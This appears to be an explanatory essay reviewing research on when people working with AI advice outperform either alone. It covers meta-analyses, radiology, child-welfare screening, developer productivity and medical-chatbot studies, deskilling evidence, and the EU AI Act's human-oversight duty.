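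Augmentation is the right test when a person has to make the decision, for example because the law requires it. Otherwise the test is easy to pass. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that people can improve just by copying a more accurate AI, which leaves it unclear why they should be involved at all.

### What the pooled experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured the performance of the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. The effect size, Hedges' g, is the difference between two average scores, measured in standard deviations and corrected for small samples.

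People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). The second comparison varied with the task and with who was better at it:

| Experiments | People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone (g) |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Person better than the AI | +0.46 |
| AI better than the person | −0.54 |
| Decision tasks (choosing among fixed options) | −0.27 |
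| Creation tasks (producing open-ended content) | +0.19 |

The figure for creation tasks is based on only 34 effect sizes and could be due to chance, although it differs significantly from the figure for decision tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that writing a document or making a picture requires some insight but also a lot of routine work, which the AI can take over. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each did the whole task, and the person then chose between their answers.

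One study in the analysis gave the same pool of participants an equally accurate AI for different tasks:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying bird images | 81% | 73% | 90% |

If the person's errors and the AI's were independent, at least one of them would be right on about 88% of the reviews and 95% of the bird images. A team that always chose the right answer when either had it would therefore have beaten the better of the two by about 15 percentage points in both tasks. In practice, people working with the AI beat the better of the two by 9 points on the birds and fell 4 points short on the reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. A general reluctance to take advice could explain only the loss on the reviews, because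 to gain on the birds people must have accepted the AI's corrections and rejected many of its mistakes.

Showing explanations or the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average, but the effect of showing confidence may depend on how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones. In the experiment in *Beyond Accuracy*, every AI was right 66% of the time, but the quality of their confidence scores varied. The better the scores separated right answers from wrong ones, the more often participants with AI help beat both their own unaided accuracy and the AI's. Raising the AUC of the scores by 0.1 went with a gain of about 2 percentage points over the better of the two.

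The analysis leaves out tasks that a person or an AI can't do alone, since there is no solo result to compare with. The results also varied so widely that the averages poorly predict what would happen in any particular hospital or office.

### What happened with newer AI

The experiments in the 2024 analysis mostly used older kinds of AI, and there was some reason to expect improvement. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the studies from 2022 and 2023, taken alone, showed no overall effect in either direction.

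A much larger update doesn't support this. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all of them new to the analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). Only 171 effect sizes, from 54 experiments, allow the second comparison. Removing eight outlying experiments shrinks that gap to −0.20, so the update doesn't show that it has grown since 2024.

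AI agents found the papers, read them and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, and an agent built on another company's model agreed with 83% of the decisions about which papers to include. The benefits over people alone were larger in small experiments, so the figure of 0.53 may be too high.

Two results differ from those of the 2024 analysis. Experiments in which the AI gave explanations now show more augmentation. Experiments in which the person and the AI handled different parts of the work also show more augmentation, and their combined results compare better with those of whichever performs better alone. The 2024 analysis had found only three experiments with a planned division of work. But these findings come from comparing different studies, and the researchers tested many features without correcting for the number of tests. Studies that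 divide the work may also use tasks that suit it.

### Why a stronger AI leaves less to add

Complementarity depends on each side correcting the other's errors, as Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) show formally in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other*. For a yes-or-no question, suppose the person keeps any answer that the AI shares. Then:

accuracy together − AI's accuracy = share of cases where she overrules a wrong AI − share where she overrules a right AI

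accuracy together − her own accuracy = share of cases where the advice corrects her − share where it misleads her

Both differences must be positive. The selective radiologist in the earlier 100-case example overruled the model 8 times when it was wrong and 8 times when it was right, so her accuracy only matched the model's.

A better AI helps the person more but leaves her less to correct. If a person and an AI are each right 80% of the time and make independent errors, they disagree on 32 cases in 100, and each is right in 16 of them. The person could therefore add up to 16 percentage points to the AI's accuracy. If the AI improves to 95%, they disagree on 23 cases and the person is right in only four, so she could add at most 4 points. She would add nothing if she also kept her own answer in four of the 19 cases where she is wrong and the AI is right.

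People who work with an AI may stop looking for its errors. In seven clinical case studies, Campagner and colleagues found what they call a "dominance trap", in which people are discouraged from correcting an AI that performs much better than they do. They also found that, despite automation bias, a person and an AI can still do better together than either would alone if their errors are different enough.

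These calculations assume that the person and the AI answer the same question from what they already know. A person working with a very accurate AI may contribute more by giving it information it lacks, such as a patient's new symptom, than by checking its answer.

### Different errors

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, measured how much is gained from a partner who makes different mistakes. They asked 145 people to classify distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as "bear" and "oven", and ran five image classifiers, now old, on the same photographs. No participant saw a classifier's answer. Instead, a statistical model combined the two:

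1. The person picks a category and rates her confidence as low, medium or high. The classifier gives every category a probability.
2. From photographs with known answers, the statistical model learns how accurate each side is, what the confidence ratings mean, and how closely the two sides' underlying scores move together.
3. For a new photograph, it calculates the probability of each category from both sides' answers.

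The third quantity in step 2 is a correlation, ρ. It was about 0.7 between two people, 0.65 to 0.75 between two classifiers, and only about 0.4 between a person and a classifier. Its effect is easiest to see with two equally good judges. Call a judge's "signal" the distance by which the right category's score tends to stand out, relative to the noise. Then:

signal of the pair = signal of one judge × √(2 / (1 + ρ))

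Adding a second person (ρ = 0.7) strengthens the signal by about 8%, compared with about 20% for an equally good classifier (ρ = 0.4). So a classifier that is somewhat worse than a person can still help her more than another person would.

Steyvers and colleagues use "complementarity" to mean that a mixed pair, one person and one classifier, beats both two people and two classifiers. They found it only in a narrow range where the person and the classifier had similar accuracy. With the correlations above and equal noise, their formulas imply that the person's signal must be at least about 79% as strong as the classifier's for the mixed pair to beat two classifiers.

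On the most distorted photographs, combining the answers alone gave an accuracy of 63.6%. Adding both sides' confidence and allowing for the categories each side tended to confuse raised it to 74.8%.

Steyvers and colleagues conclude that AI advice should be as independent of human judgement as possible. An ordinary decision aid works against this, because a radiologist who sees the model's answer first may start to share its mistakes. A hospital could instead have her record her opinion and then use a formula to combine it with the model's answer, if it had enough past cases with known diagnoses. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* adapts the method to language models.

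### No free lunch

Those past cases are essential. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, consider fixed rules for making a yes-or-no decision from two calibrated probabilities, one given by a person and one by an AI. They prove that a rule is guaranteed to do no worse than even the less accurate of the two only if it always follows the same one, except when the other is completely certain.

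A constructed example shows how sensible rules can fail. Suppose a radiologist and a model assess 100 X-rays:

| X-rays | Radiologist's probability of disease | Model's probability of disease | Diseased |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 60% | 20% | 15 |
| 15 | 20% | 60% | 15 |
| 10 | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| 60 | 20% | 20% | 0 |

Suppose a radiologist and a model each estimate the probability of disease from the same 100 patients' X-rays. The radiologist says 60% for 25 patients, of whom 15 have the disease, and 20% for the other 75, of whom 15 have it. The model's estimates have the same totals, so both are calibrated. Each alone gets 75 patients right by answering "diseased" above 50%. But they disagree about every diseased patient, with one saying 60% and the other 20%, and they both say 60% for the same ten healthy patients. Averaging their probabilities therefore gives 40% for every diseased patient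 and 60% for those ten healthy ones, and gets only 60 patients right. Following whichever of them is more confident also gets 60 right, because an estimate of 20% is further from 50% than an estimate of 60% is.

The radiologist's estimate of 20% is accurate across all the X-rays she gives it to, but not across the ones for which the model gives 60%. Someone who had seen how her answers and the model's relate to the diagnoses would call every disagreement "diseased" and get all 100 right.

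The theorem shows that good calibration on both sides isn't enough to guarantee that a combination works. It doesn't show that averaging usually fails, and real X-rays are unlikely to follow such a perverse pattern. Peng and colleagues identify two conditions under which combinations do work. Either the two parties' judgements are independent, or there is data on how their answers are related, which the methods for learning to defer use. Neither condition is guaranteed when a doctor sees a probability on a screen. The exception for certainty also suggests a cautious arrangement, in which one party decides and the other steps in only for obvious mistakes, such as a forecast that ignores a broken leg.

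### Testing whether an expert knows something more

An expert can be less accurate than an algorithm and still have information that the algorithm lacks. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) devised a test for this in *Auditing for Human Expertise* and applied it to 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the stomach or bowel. Doctors had to decide whom to admit to hospital. The standard risk score for such patients, the Glasgow-Blatchford score, uses nine facts, including blood pressure and pulse, but not whether the patient takes blood thinners, which a doctor can ask about.

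The test has four steps:

1. Find pairs of patients who are identical on all nine facts.
2. For each pair, toss a coin to decide whether to swap the doctors' decisions, so that one patient gets the other's.
3. Count the wrong decisions in the shuffled data, and repeat the shuffling many times.
4. If the real decisions contain fewer errors than nearly all the shuffled ones, the doctors were using something beyond the nine facts.

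Among 1,000 pairs of identical patients, swapping the doctors' decisions within each pair would have added errors in 42 pairs and removed them in two. It would have made no difference in the other 956, because both patients had the same decision or the same outcome. If the doctors had known nothing extra, a result this lopsided would have occurred less than once in a thousand tries.

Yet the doctors were right about 55% of patients, while a rule that admits everyone who scores above 1 was right about 60%. No algorithm restricted to those nine facts could reproduce what the doctors knew, though one that also had the list of medicines might. The test also gives little indication of how useful the extra knowledge is. Alur and colleagues call it a test of a necessary condition for complementarity, since someone still has to find a way to use what the doctors know.

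### Useful information, badly combined

The radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment had useful extra information from the patients' histories, and Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much it could improve on the model's predictions. They used AUC, which here is the chance that a diseased patient gets a higher predicted probability of disease than a healthy one. The model alone reached 0.85. An ideal combination of its predictions and the radiologists' own assessments would have reached 0.88, but the radiologists didn't achieve this modest gain.

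Treating the model's prediction as independent evidence sometimes moved radiologists' estimates in the wrong direction. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition, a radiologist sees a shadow and estimates a 60% chance that her patient has it, and the model predicts 30%. Because 30% is higher than the average patient's risk, a radiologist who treats it as new evidence will raise her estimate. But if the model's prediction is based on the same shadow, she should lower her estimate. When the model's prediction was between 20% and 60%, radiologists who saw it gave higher probabilities on average than those who didn't, whereas correct reasoning would have led to lower ones.

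Agarwal and colleagues then worked out who should decide each case. They sorted cases using only the model's prediction and counted $10 for each reading by a radiologist. The answer depends on the cost of a missed diagnosis. For airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lung, the model should decide nearly every case if a miss costs less than $100. If a miss is very costly, radiologists should read about half the cases, mostly without seeing the model's prediction. Radiologists did better than the model on cases where it was unsure. Where seeing its prediction improved their readings, the model alone did better than radiologists who had seen it.

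Agarwal and colleagues conclude that radiologists should mostly work separately from the AI rather than with its assistance. This conclusion depends on how the radiologists behaved, so training could change it. If they had combined the information correctly, far more cases would have gone to a radiologist with AI assistance. Agarwal and colleagues also say that the result may not hold for generative AI, which can do more than supply a probability.

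### The argument for a person in the loop

Organisations often keep a person in charge of an AI's decisions as a safeguard. As a claim about accuracy, the argument runs:

1. The person can recognise at least some of the AI's wrong advice.
2. When she recognises it, she will act on it.
3. Her interventions do more good than harm.
4. Decisions are therefore better with her than without her.

The first premise holds for some people and tasks. The emergency doctors could distinguish between patients whom the score did not separate, and people could spot many of the AI's mistakes about birds. But people were barely better than chance at spotting fake hotel reviews to begin with. An overseer needs evidence of her own and time to examine it, and a job title doesn't provide them.

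People can know when not to rely on a computer and still rely on it, like the airline pilots who acted on a false fire alert although they knew that one alert wasn't enough. A clerk who has to justify every departure from a computer's recommendation, but never has to justify following one, has a reason to let the computer's mistakes through.

The third premise is the hardest to establish, because mistaken interventions are easy to overlook. Hospital staff remember the radiologist who caught the model's error and may never count the correct diagnoses she overturned. On the hotel reviews, people did more harm than good. If all errors are equally bad, an overseer improves on an AI's yes-or-no decisions only when she is right in more than half of the cases where she overrules it, however rarely she does so.

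Errors are rarely equally harmful, however. The most accurate way to use the bleeding score was to admit only patients who scored above 7. This was right 79% of the time, but it would have sent home 27% of the patients who needed hospital care or came to harm. The doctors admitted 99% of those patients, but also many who didn't need to be admitted. If sending home a patient who needs care does 20 times as much harm as a needless admission, an overseer who adds 15 needless admissions to prevent one dangerous discharge still reduces the total harm. But a lower threshold on the score could achieve much the same, so the doctors' caution alone isn't a reason to keep them involved in the decision.

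An organisation can check the third premise by recording what the AI recommended, what the person decided and what happened. Without these records, it relies on an assumption that experiments have often contradicted.

### The legal duty of oversight

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, companies must supply these systems in a way that lets overseers understand their limits, monitor them and interpret their output correctly. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of what the article calls "automation bias", disregard or reverse the output, and stop the system.

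The high-risk rules do not apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules* dates that law to 24 July 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of how people use them. For AI in products that EU safety law already covers, the date is August 2028.

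Awareness is a weak remedy for automation bias, since errors in the advice misled even the trained physicians in the ChatGPT trial. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the law's duty to enable awareness will be hard to enforce, and that its focus on the companies supplying AI neglects design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a supplier can't control how many cases a bank gives each loan officer per hour.

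Ben Green, an American researcher on technology policy, reviewed 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and argued that people can't do what the policies ask of them. He also argued that oversight rules make matters worse by giving governments a reason to adopt faulty algorithms and a front-line employee to blame when the algorithms fail. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, the researcher Johannes Walter similarly complains that too many people treat human oversight as a panacea.

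Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm, and to show evidence that its form of oversight works, before the public or its representatives decide whether to approve it. This amounts to testing the three premises in advance. The process would be slow and might block some algorithms that are better than the officials they would replace, but an agency has little basis for calling its overseers a safeguard if it can't show that they catch errors.

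### Reasons other than accuracy

People may want a human to make a decision even if she is less accurate than a model, partly because someone should have to explain the decision and answer for it. Holding her accountable is fair only if she has real control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for the failure of a system they could barely influence. A loan officer who has 30 seconds to approve each of a model's refusals is in that position, and her signature makes it harder to hold the bank responsible.

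Another reason is that a refused applicant should be able to challenge the decision before someone with the power to change it. EU data protection law already gives people a right to human intervention in many cases where a computer alone makes a decision that seriously affects them.

Neither reason requires a person to check every decision. A bank could let a model handle routine applications, name a manager who is responsible for its results, and employ fewer, better-informed reviewers for appeals. An appeal can also improve accuracy, because the applicant may bring facts that the model lacked, such as proof that a debt on her record belongs to someone else. Information of this kind makes complementarity possible. However, appeals don't help people who don't know they can appeal or can't spare the time.

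## What happens when AI advice is used at work and at home

Most experiments on AI advice last an hour or less, and participants never use the system again. A radiologist may use one system for years, on patients whose diagnosis nobody knows yet. Over that time she can learn where it fails, get into the habit of accepting its answers, or lose practice at working without it. Her employer decides how many cases she reads and who takes the blame for a mistake.

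### Breast screening in Sweden

The MASAI trial tested AI in a Swedish breast screening programme, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. According to Lund University, the AI gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists would read it. The AI also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists, who still decided which women to recall for further tests.

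*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results of a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. The researchers counted interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next screening round or within two years. According to HealthDay (2026), there were 1.55 interval cancers per thousand women with AI and 1.76 without it.

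That is a 12% drop, but only about 11 fewer cancers (roughly 82 against 93), so it could be due to chance. The trial was designed to show that AI-supported screening was not meaningfully worse, and it did. The evidence that it was better comes from the cancers found at screening. *AI-Supported Mammography detected more cancers during screening* (Kohli, 2026) describes earlier analyses in which AI support raised that number by 29% and cut radiologists' reading work by 44%. These figures imply that standard screening found about 5.0 cancers per thousand women and missed 1.76, a sensitivity of 74%, while AI-supported screening found about 6.4 and missed 1.55, a sensitivity of about 80%. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, according to epocrates.

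These results are reassuring about over-reliance. In the experiments with planted errors, radiologists often overlooked cancers that the AI had not flagged and accepted ratings that were too high. If they had done so in MASAI often enough to outweigh the AI's help, interval cancers or false alarms would have risen, and neither did. But the trial doesn't show how often a radiologist followed a wrong mark. It also can't separate the effect of the marks from the effect of the sorting, because it compared two whole screening procedures. No group of women had their mammograms read by the AI alone, so the trial can't test for complementarity.

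A 44% cut in reading work means about 1.1 readings per woman instead of two, so only around one woman in ten had a second reading. The AI replaced most of the second readers, and the remaining radiologist could use the AI's marks as help.

### Call screeners who saw faulty scores

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, screeners answer a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect and decide which cases to send for investigation. Since August 2016 they have also seen a risk score from 1 to 20, which a model calculates from records such as the family's past contact with welfare services and the courts. If the model predicts a high enough risk that a child will be removed from home, the software labels the investigation "mandatory", and the screener needs a supervisor's approval to close the case.

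A system fault gave the model some wrong inputs, often by replacing a family's records with zeros. Most scores were still close to what they should have been, but some were far off. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used the fault to study how the screeners responded to wrong advice, which nobody could ethically have planted in real cases of suspected abuse. The data cover 11,802 cases from before and after the model was introduced.

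The screeners did pay attention to the score. They investigated about 45% of cases both before and after the model was introduced, but chose different kinds of cases. Among cases that qualified for the mandatory label, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

They also departed from the score more often when it was wrong:

- They investigated 66% of all cases that carried the mandatory label, but 57% of those that carried it only because of the fault.
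- Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have had a higher score, and about 30% of the rest.
- They investigated cases that deserved the mandatory label about equally often whatever score they saw, even when it was more than 12 points too low.

Visits to the families suggest that the screeners were right to worry. When social workers investigated a case whose score of 11 to 15 was too low, they offered the family services more than half the time, compared with 15% of the time for other cases in that range.

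The screeners were much better at correcting scores that were too low than scores that were too high. Perhaps they considered an unnecessary visit less serious than a missed case of abuse. Over half of the wrongly labelled cases still went for investigation, although some may have deserved it for reasons the model didn't cover.

De-Arteaga and colleagues counted a score as wrong if it differed from what the model would have shown without the fault. A screener could therefore "correct" a wrong score without suspecting it, by listening to the caller and reading the family's records. Many participants in laboratory experiments have no such independent evidence. The screeners had also learned the job before the model existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later, who have always worked with a score, would do as well.

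The software didn't explain its scores. A list of the model's inputs might have exposed the fault, because a screener would have seen zeros where she expected a long history. But the list might also have discouraged her from opening the full records, which had the correct information.

### Developers who thought they were faster

The screeners received a score whether or not they wanted one. Software developers usually decide when to ask an AI for help, so it matters whether they know when AI is helpful.

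*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment conducted for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, from large software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. After a developer described a task, the researchers randomly allowed or prohibited the use of AI for it. The developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI features, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which are now old models.

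The developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they were allowed to use AI. Before starting, they had predicted that AI would cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still thought it had cut it by 20%. Economists and machine-learning experts had predicted even larger reductions, of 39% and 38% respectively.

The developers' forecasts for individual tasks correlated fairly well with the actual times (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without), so they weren't bad at judging time in general. But they did each task only once, either with AI or without, so they never found out how long it would have taken the other way. Some said that working with AI took less effort, and they may have wrongly assumed that it was also faster.

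The developers rejected more than half of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to the code they kept. By the usual measures, they might look cautious or even prone to under-reliance. Their mistake was deciding to ask the AI in the first place, because prompting it, waiting for it and checking its output took time, and much of the output was unusable. The AI also lacked unwritten knowledge about the projects, and the slowdown was larger on tasks the developers knew well. Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to unfamiliar or smaller projects, where even the AI of that time might have saved time.

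METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. METR (2026) reports these estimates:

| Developers | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, 10 of the same developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The second trial suggests that AI now saves time, but the confidence intervals for both of its estimates include zero. METR calls the data unreliable because some developers and tasks are missing. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, although a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour may also have deterred them. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. The true saving is therefore probably larger than the estimates.

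The developers seem to have some idea of which tasks AI helps with most, even if they overestimate how much it helps in general. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, reanalysed the data and estimated that AI saved 6% of the time overall, but 12% on tasks for which developers had predicted a large saving.

Self-reports remain much higher than any of these measurements. In a May survey by METR (2026), the median respondent said AI tools had tripled their speed. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of how much AI had raised the value of their work, perhaps because they knew about the first trial. People's reluctance to work without AI isn't good evidence that it helps either, since the developers in that trial also believed it was helping them.

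### Asking a chatbot about symptoms

Developers can test an AI's code by running it, but someone with a sudden headache has no comparable way to check an AI's advice and may not know which symptoms to mention.

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues asked 1,298 British adults to imagine being the patient in one of ten medical scenarios. Participants listed the conditions they might have and chose what to do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had agreed on the best choice for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or their own knowledge.

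Given the full scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They were no better at choosing what to do than the control group, whose odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times theirs. If a third of the chatbot users' answers included a relevant condition, about 47% of the control group's would have.

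The conversations show where the models' knowledge got lost:

| Stage | Cases with at least one relevant condition |
|---|---|
| Model reads the full scenario | 91% to 99%, depending on the model |
| Model mentions one while talking to a participant | 66% to 73% |
| Participant includes one in the final answer | under 34.5% |

The models did worse when talking to participants than when reading the scenario directly, largely because they were missing information. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that 16 began with only some of the relevant details. In seven of those, the person added symptoms later. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited how useful the model's answer could be. The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and a model told one to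 seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Even when a model mentioned a relevant condition, participants left it out about half the time. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Participants listed 1.3 conditions, of which 39% were relevant, so they were only slightly better than chance at picking the good suggestions. They both under-relied and over-relied on the models, dropping right advice and keeping wrong advice, because they could barely tell the two apart.

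Newer models would probably do better than those in the study, which took place in 2024, but a model that already names a relevant condition 95% of the time has little room to improve on that part of the task. More accuracy was lost in the conversation, so a chatbot that asks about other symptoms before it answers, as a doctor would, might help more than one with greater medical knowledge. Testing this would require real people, because when Bean and colleagues had a language model play the patient, the simulated patient named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and its scores in each scenario didn't predict how people had done. People with real symptoms might also behave differently, since they can describe what they feel but may be frightened.

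### An AI assistant for investors

Lay users did better with AI in a study of real investments. In *Generative AI and Retail Investment*, Baldinger (2026) examined an American wealth-management platform that introduced an assistant based on ChatGPT and Gemini in November 2024. Investors asked it about topics such as their holdings, taxes and retirement, then made their own decisions. Baldinger could link these exchanges to the investors' trades.

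Many private investors hold only a few individual stocks, which exposes them to risks that a broad index fund would spread out. After investors started using the assistant, their investment in index funds relative to individual stocks rose by 7.6 percentage points. Baldinger also estimated their "return loss", the expected return they gave up by diversifying too little for the risk they took. It fell by 0.43 percentage points on average, or $430 a year on a $100,000 portfolio, and by 1.01 points for the least diversified portfolios.

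Investors weren't randomly assigned to use the assistant, so Baldinger used staggered difference-in-differences, which compares people who have started using it with similar people who haven't started yet. Suppose the index-fund share of one group rises from 40% to 50% after they start, while the share of those who haven't started rises from 40% to 42.4%. The estimated effect is 10 − 2.4 = 7.6 percentage points. This comparison removes the effect of changes that affect everyone, such as a fall in the stock market, but not the effect of whatever led someone to start when they did. A person who has just decided to sort out her savings may open the assistant and buy an index fund in the same week, but might have bought the fund anyway. The platform, Mezzi, supplied the data, and Baldinger worked for it as an unpaid contractor with no financial interest in the company.

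If the effect is real, people relied on good advice when investing their own money. The effect also fits the index-fund experiment by Greubel and colleagues, in which a chatbot steered people towards whichever fund it promoted. Investors on the platform benefited because the assistant's advice was mostly sound, but they might have followed bad advice just as readily.

Several differences could explain why these investors gained from AI while Bean's participants didn't. "Diversify more" is good advice for most people who own a handful of stocks, so it doesn't depend much on how well they describe their situation, whereas a diagnosis does. The investors could also ask follow-up questions over weeks or months. Gupta (2026), who supervised the research, argues in *Your Portfolio on AI* that the assistant worked by personalising its advice, and notes that the platform's data cover investors' linked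 accounts at different institutions. If the assistant could draw on those accounts, investors didn't have to work out which facts to mention.

Chatbots can also reinforce what people already think. *The Double-Edged Mind* reports an experiment with 374 people in which access to a chatbot made participants more likely to enter the stock market and stay invested, but also strengthened their tendency to look for confirmation of their views.

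### When doctors lose the AI

All these studies measured how well people performed while AI was available. A hospital also needs to know how well doctors perform when the system is down, or when they move to a clinic without it.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI to assist with them. The AI highlights possible growths on the live video, and the doctor decides what to examine and remove. The researchers included only colonoscopies performed without the AI, 795 from the three months before its introduction and 648 from the three months after. The Decoder reports that 19 experienced doctors performed them all. The researchers compared the two periods by adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer).

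The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. According to HMP Global Learning Network, the confidence interval for the drop was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower after AI was introduced, adjusting for patients' age and sex. Romańczyk told *Fortune* (Rogelberg, 2025) that the result was a surprise and that over-reliance on AI might be part of the cause.

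The size of the drop is worrying, but the study can't show that AI caused it, because other things changed between the two periods it compared. The centres performed 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those with AI, so the doctors may have been more rushed. Detection with AI in the second period was 25.3%, also below the earlier rate without it. Since the AI is supposed to raise detection, this suggests that busier doctors or different patients account for some of the decline. The study also covered only one AI system.

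Even if AI did cause the drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Three months is a short time to forget something learned over many years. They may have become used to the AI's prompts and searched less carefully without them, which a reminder or a few days' practice might fix. To separate these explanations, researchers could randomly choose which centres get the AI first. Doctors from all the centres would then examine the same recorded colonoscopies unaided, with and without a reminder to search thoroughly.

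How much this loss matters depends on how often doctors work without AI. Suppose AI raises detection by 4 percentage points when it is on, and getting used to it lowers detection by 6 points when it is off. Patients then benefit overall if doctors use AI in more than 60% of colonoscopies, because at 60% the average gain (0.6 × 4 = 2.4 points) equals the average loss (0.4 × 6 = 2.4 points). We can't estimate this loss for mammography from MASAI, because its results describe how radiologists perform with AI, not how they would perform after losing it.

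### Learning from AI

People can also get better at a task by working with AI. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond (2025) studied over 5,000 customer-support workers whose company introduced an AI that suggested replies. With it, the workers resolved about 15% more problems per hour, and the least experienced gained the most. During outages, workers who had been using the AI still performed better than before they got it, so they seem to have learned from its suggestions.

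Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) analysed 5.8 million moves made by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021 and found that the players' decisions improved markedly after AI began to beat the best humans. Players study with AI but must choose their own moves in competition. This evidence is also observational, but a sudden improvement after decades of slow change is hard to explain without AI.

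A randomised experiment in a Turkish secondary school shows that a chatbot's effect on learning can depend on its design. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) let some students practise mathematics with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, and others with a version that gave hints, which teachers had helped to write, instead of answers. Both groups did much better during practice than a control group with no chatbot. In the exam that followed, which all students took without AI, those who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than the control group. Students who had received hints did about as well as the control group, so the hints prevented the harm but didn't produce lasting gains.

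The evidence that students learn less when they use AI is stronger than the evidence that experienced professionals lose skill, which rests heavily on the colonoscopy study. The evidence that people can learn from AI is at least as good as that study. AI can both help and hinder learning, depending on how people use it. A support worker who reads a suggested reply and then deals with the customer sees what a good answer looks like and whether it works. A student who copies a solution gets the answer without the practice. A radiologist who records her own opinion before she sees the AI's gets both practice and a comparison, although the comparison will mislead her when the AI is wrong.

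People can also learn how to use AI without learning more about the subject. HEC Paris describes research on 1.7 million questions that investors asked a Chinese AI platform about stocks. The research found that their questions became more targeted, which should bring them more useful answers, but it doesn't show that they became better at choosing stocks.

### Feedback, workload and blame

Even after months of use, people learn where an AI fails only if they find out when it was wrong. A radiologist may not learn for two years that she and the AI missed a cancer, and a call screener may never hear what happened to a child whose case she closed. Developers learn within minutes whether code runs, but not whether writing it themselves would have been faster. In the 2025 METR trial, developers showed no clear improvement during their first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor. An employer can supply some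 of the missing feedback, for example by sending radiologists the earlier mammograms of women later diagnosed with cancer, along with the AI's original marks.

Workload affects whether people have time to check the AI's advice. The Allegheny screeners could look through a family's records before deciding. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite earlier research in which time pressure and complex tasks increased over-reliance, but a 30-second limit did not increase it in Shaw and Nave's experiment with a chatbot. A hospital that adopts MASAI's approach could use the time it saves to give radiologists longer with difficult images. Gommers suggests, in comments reported by AJMC, that radiologists could move to other clinical work and so shorten waiting times. If the hospital instead made each radiologist read more mammograms per hour, MASAI's results might no longer apply.

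Employers also influence reliance by choosing which decisions need approval. Allegheny's screeners needed approval to close a case labelled mandatory for investigation, but not to investigate one with a low score, so they could overrule a low score more easily than a high one. This may have been deliberate, since missing a child in danger is worse than investigating a family unnecessarily.

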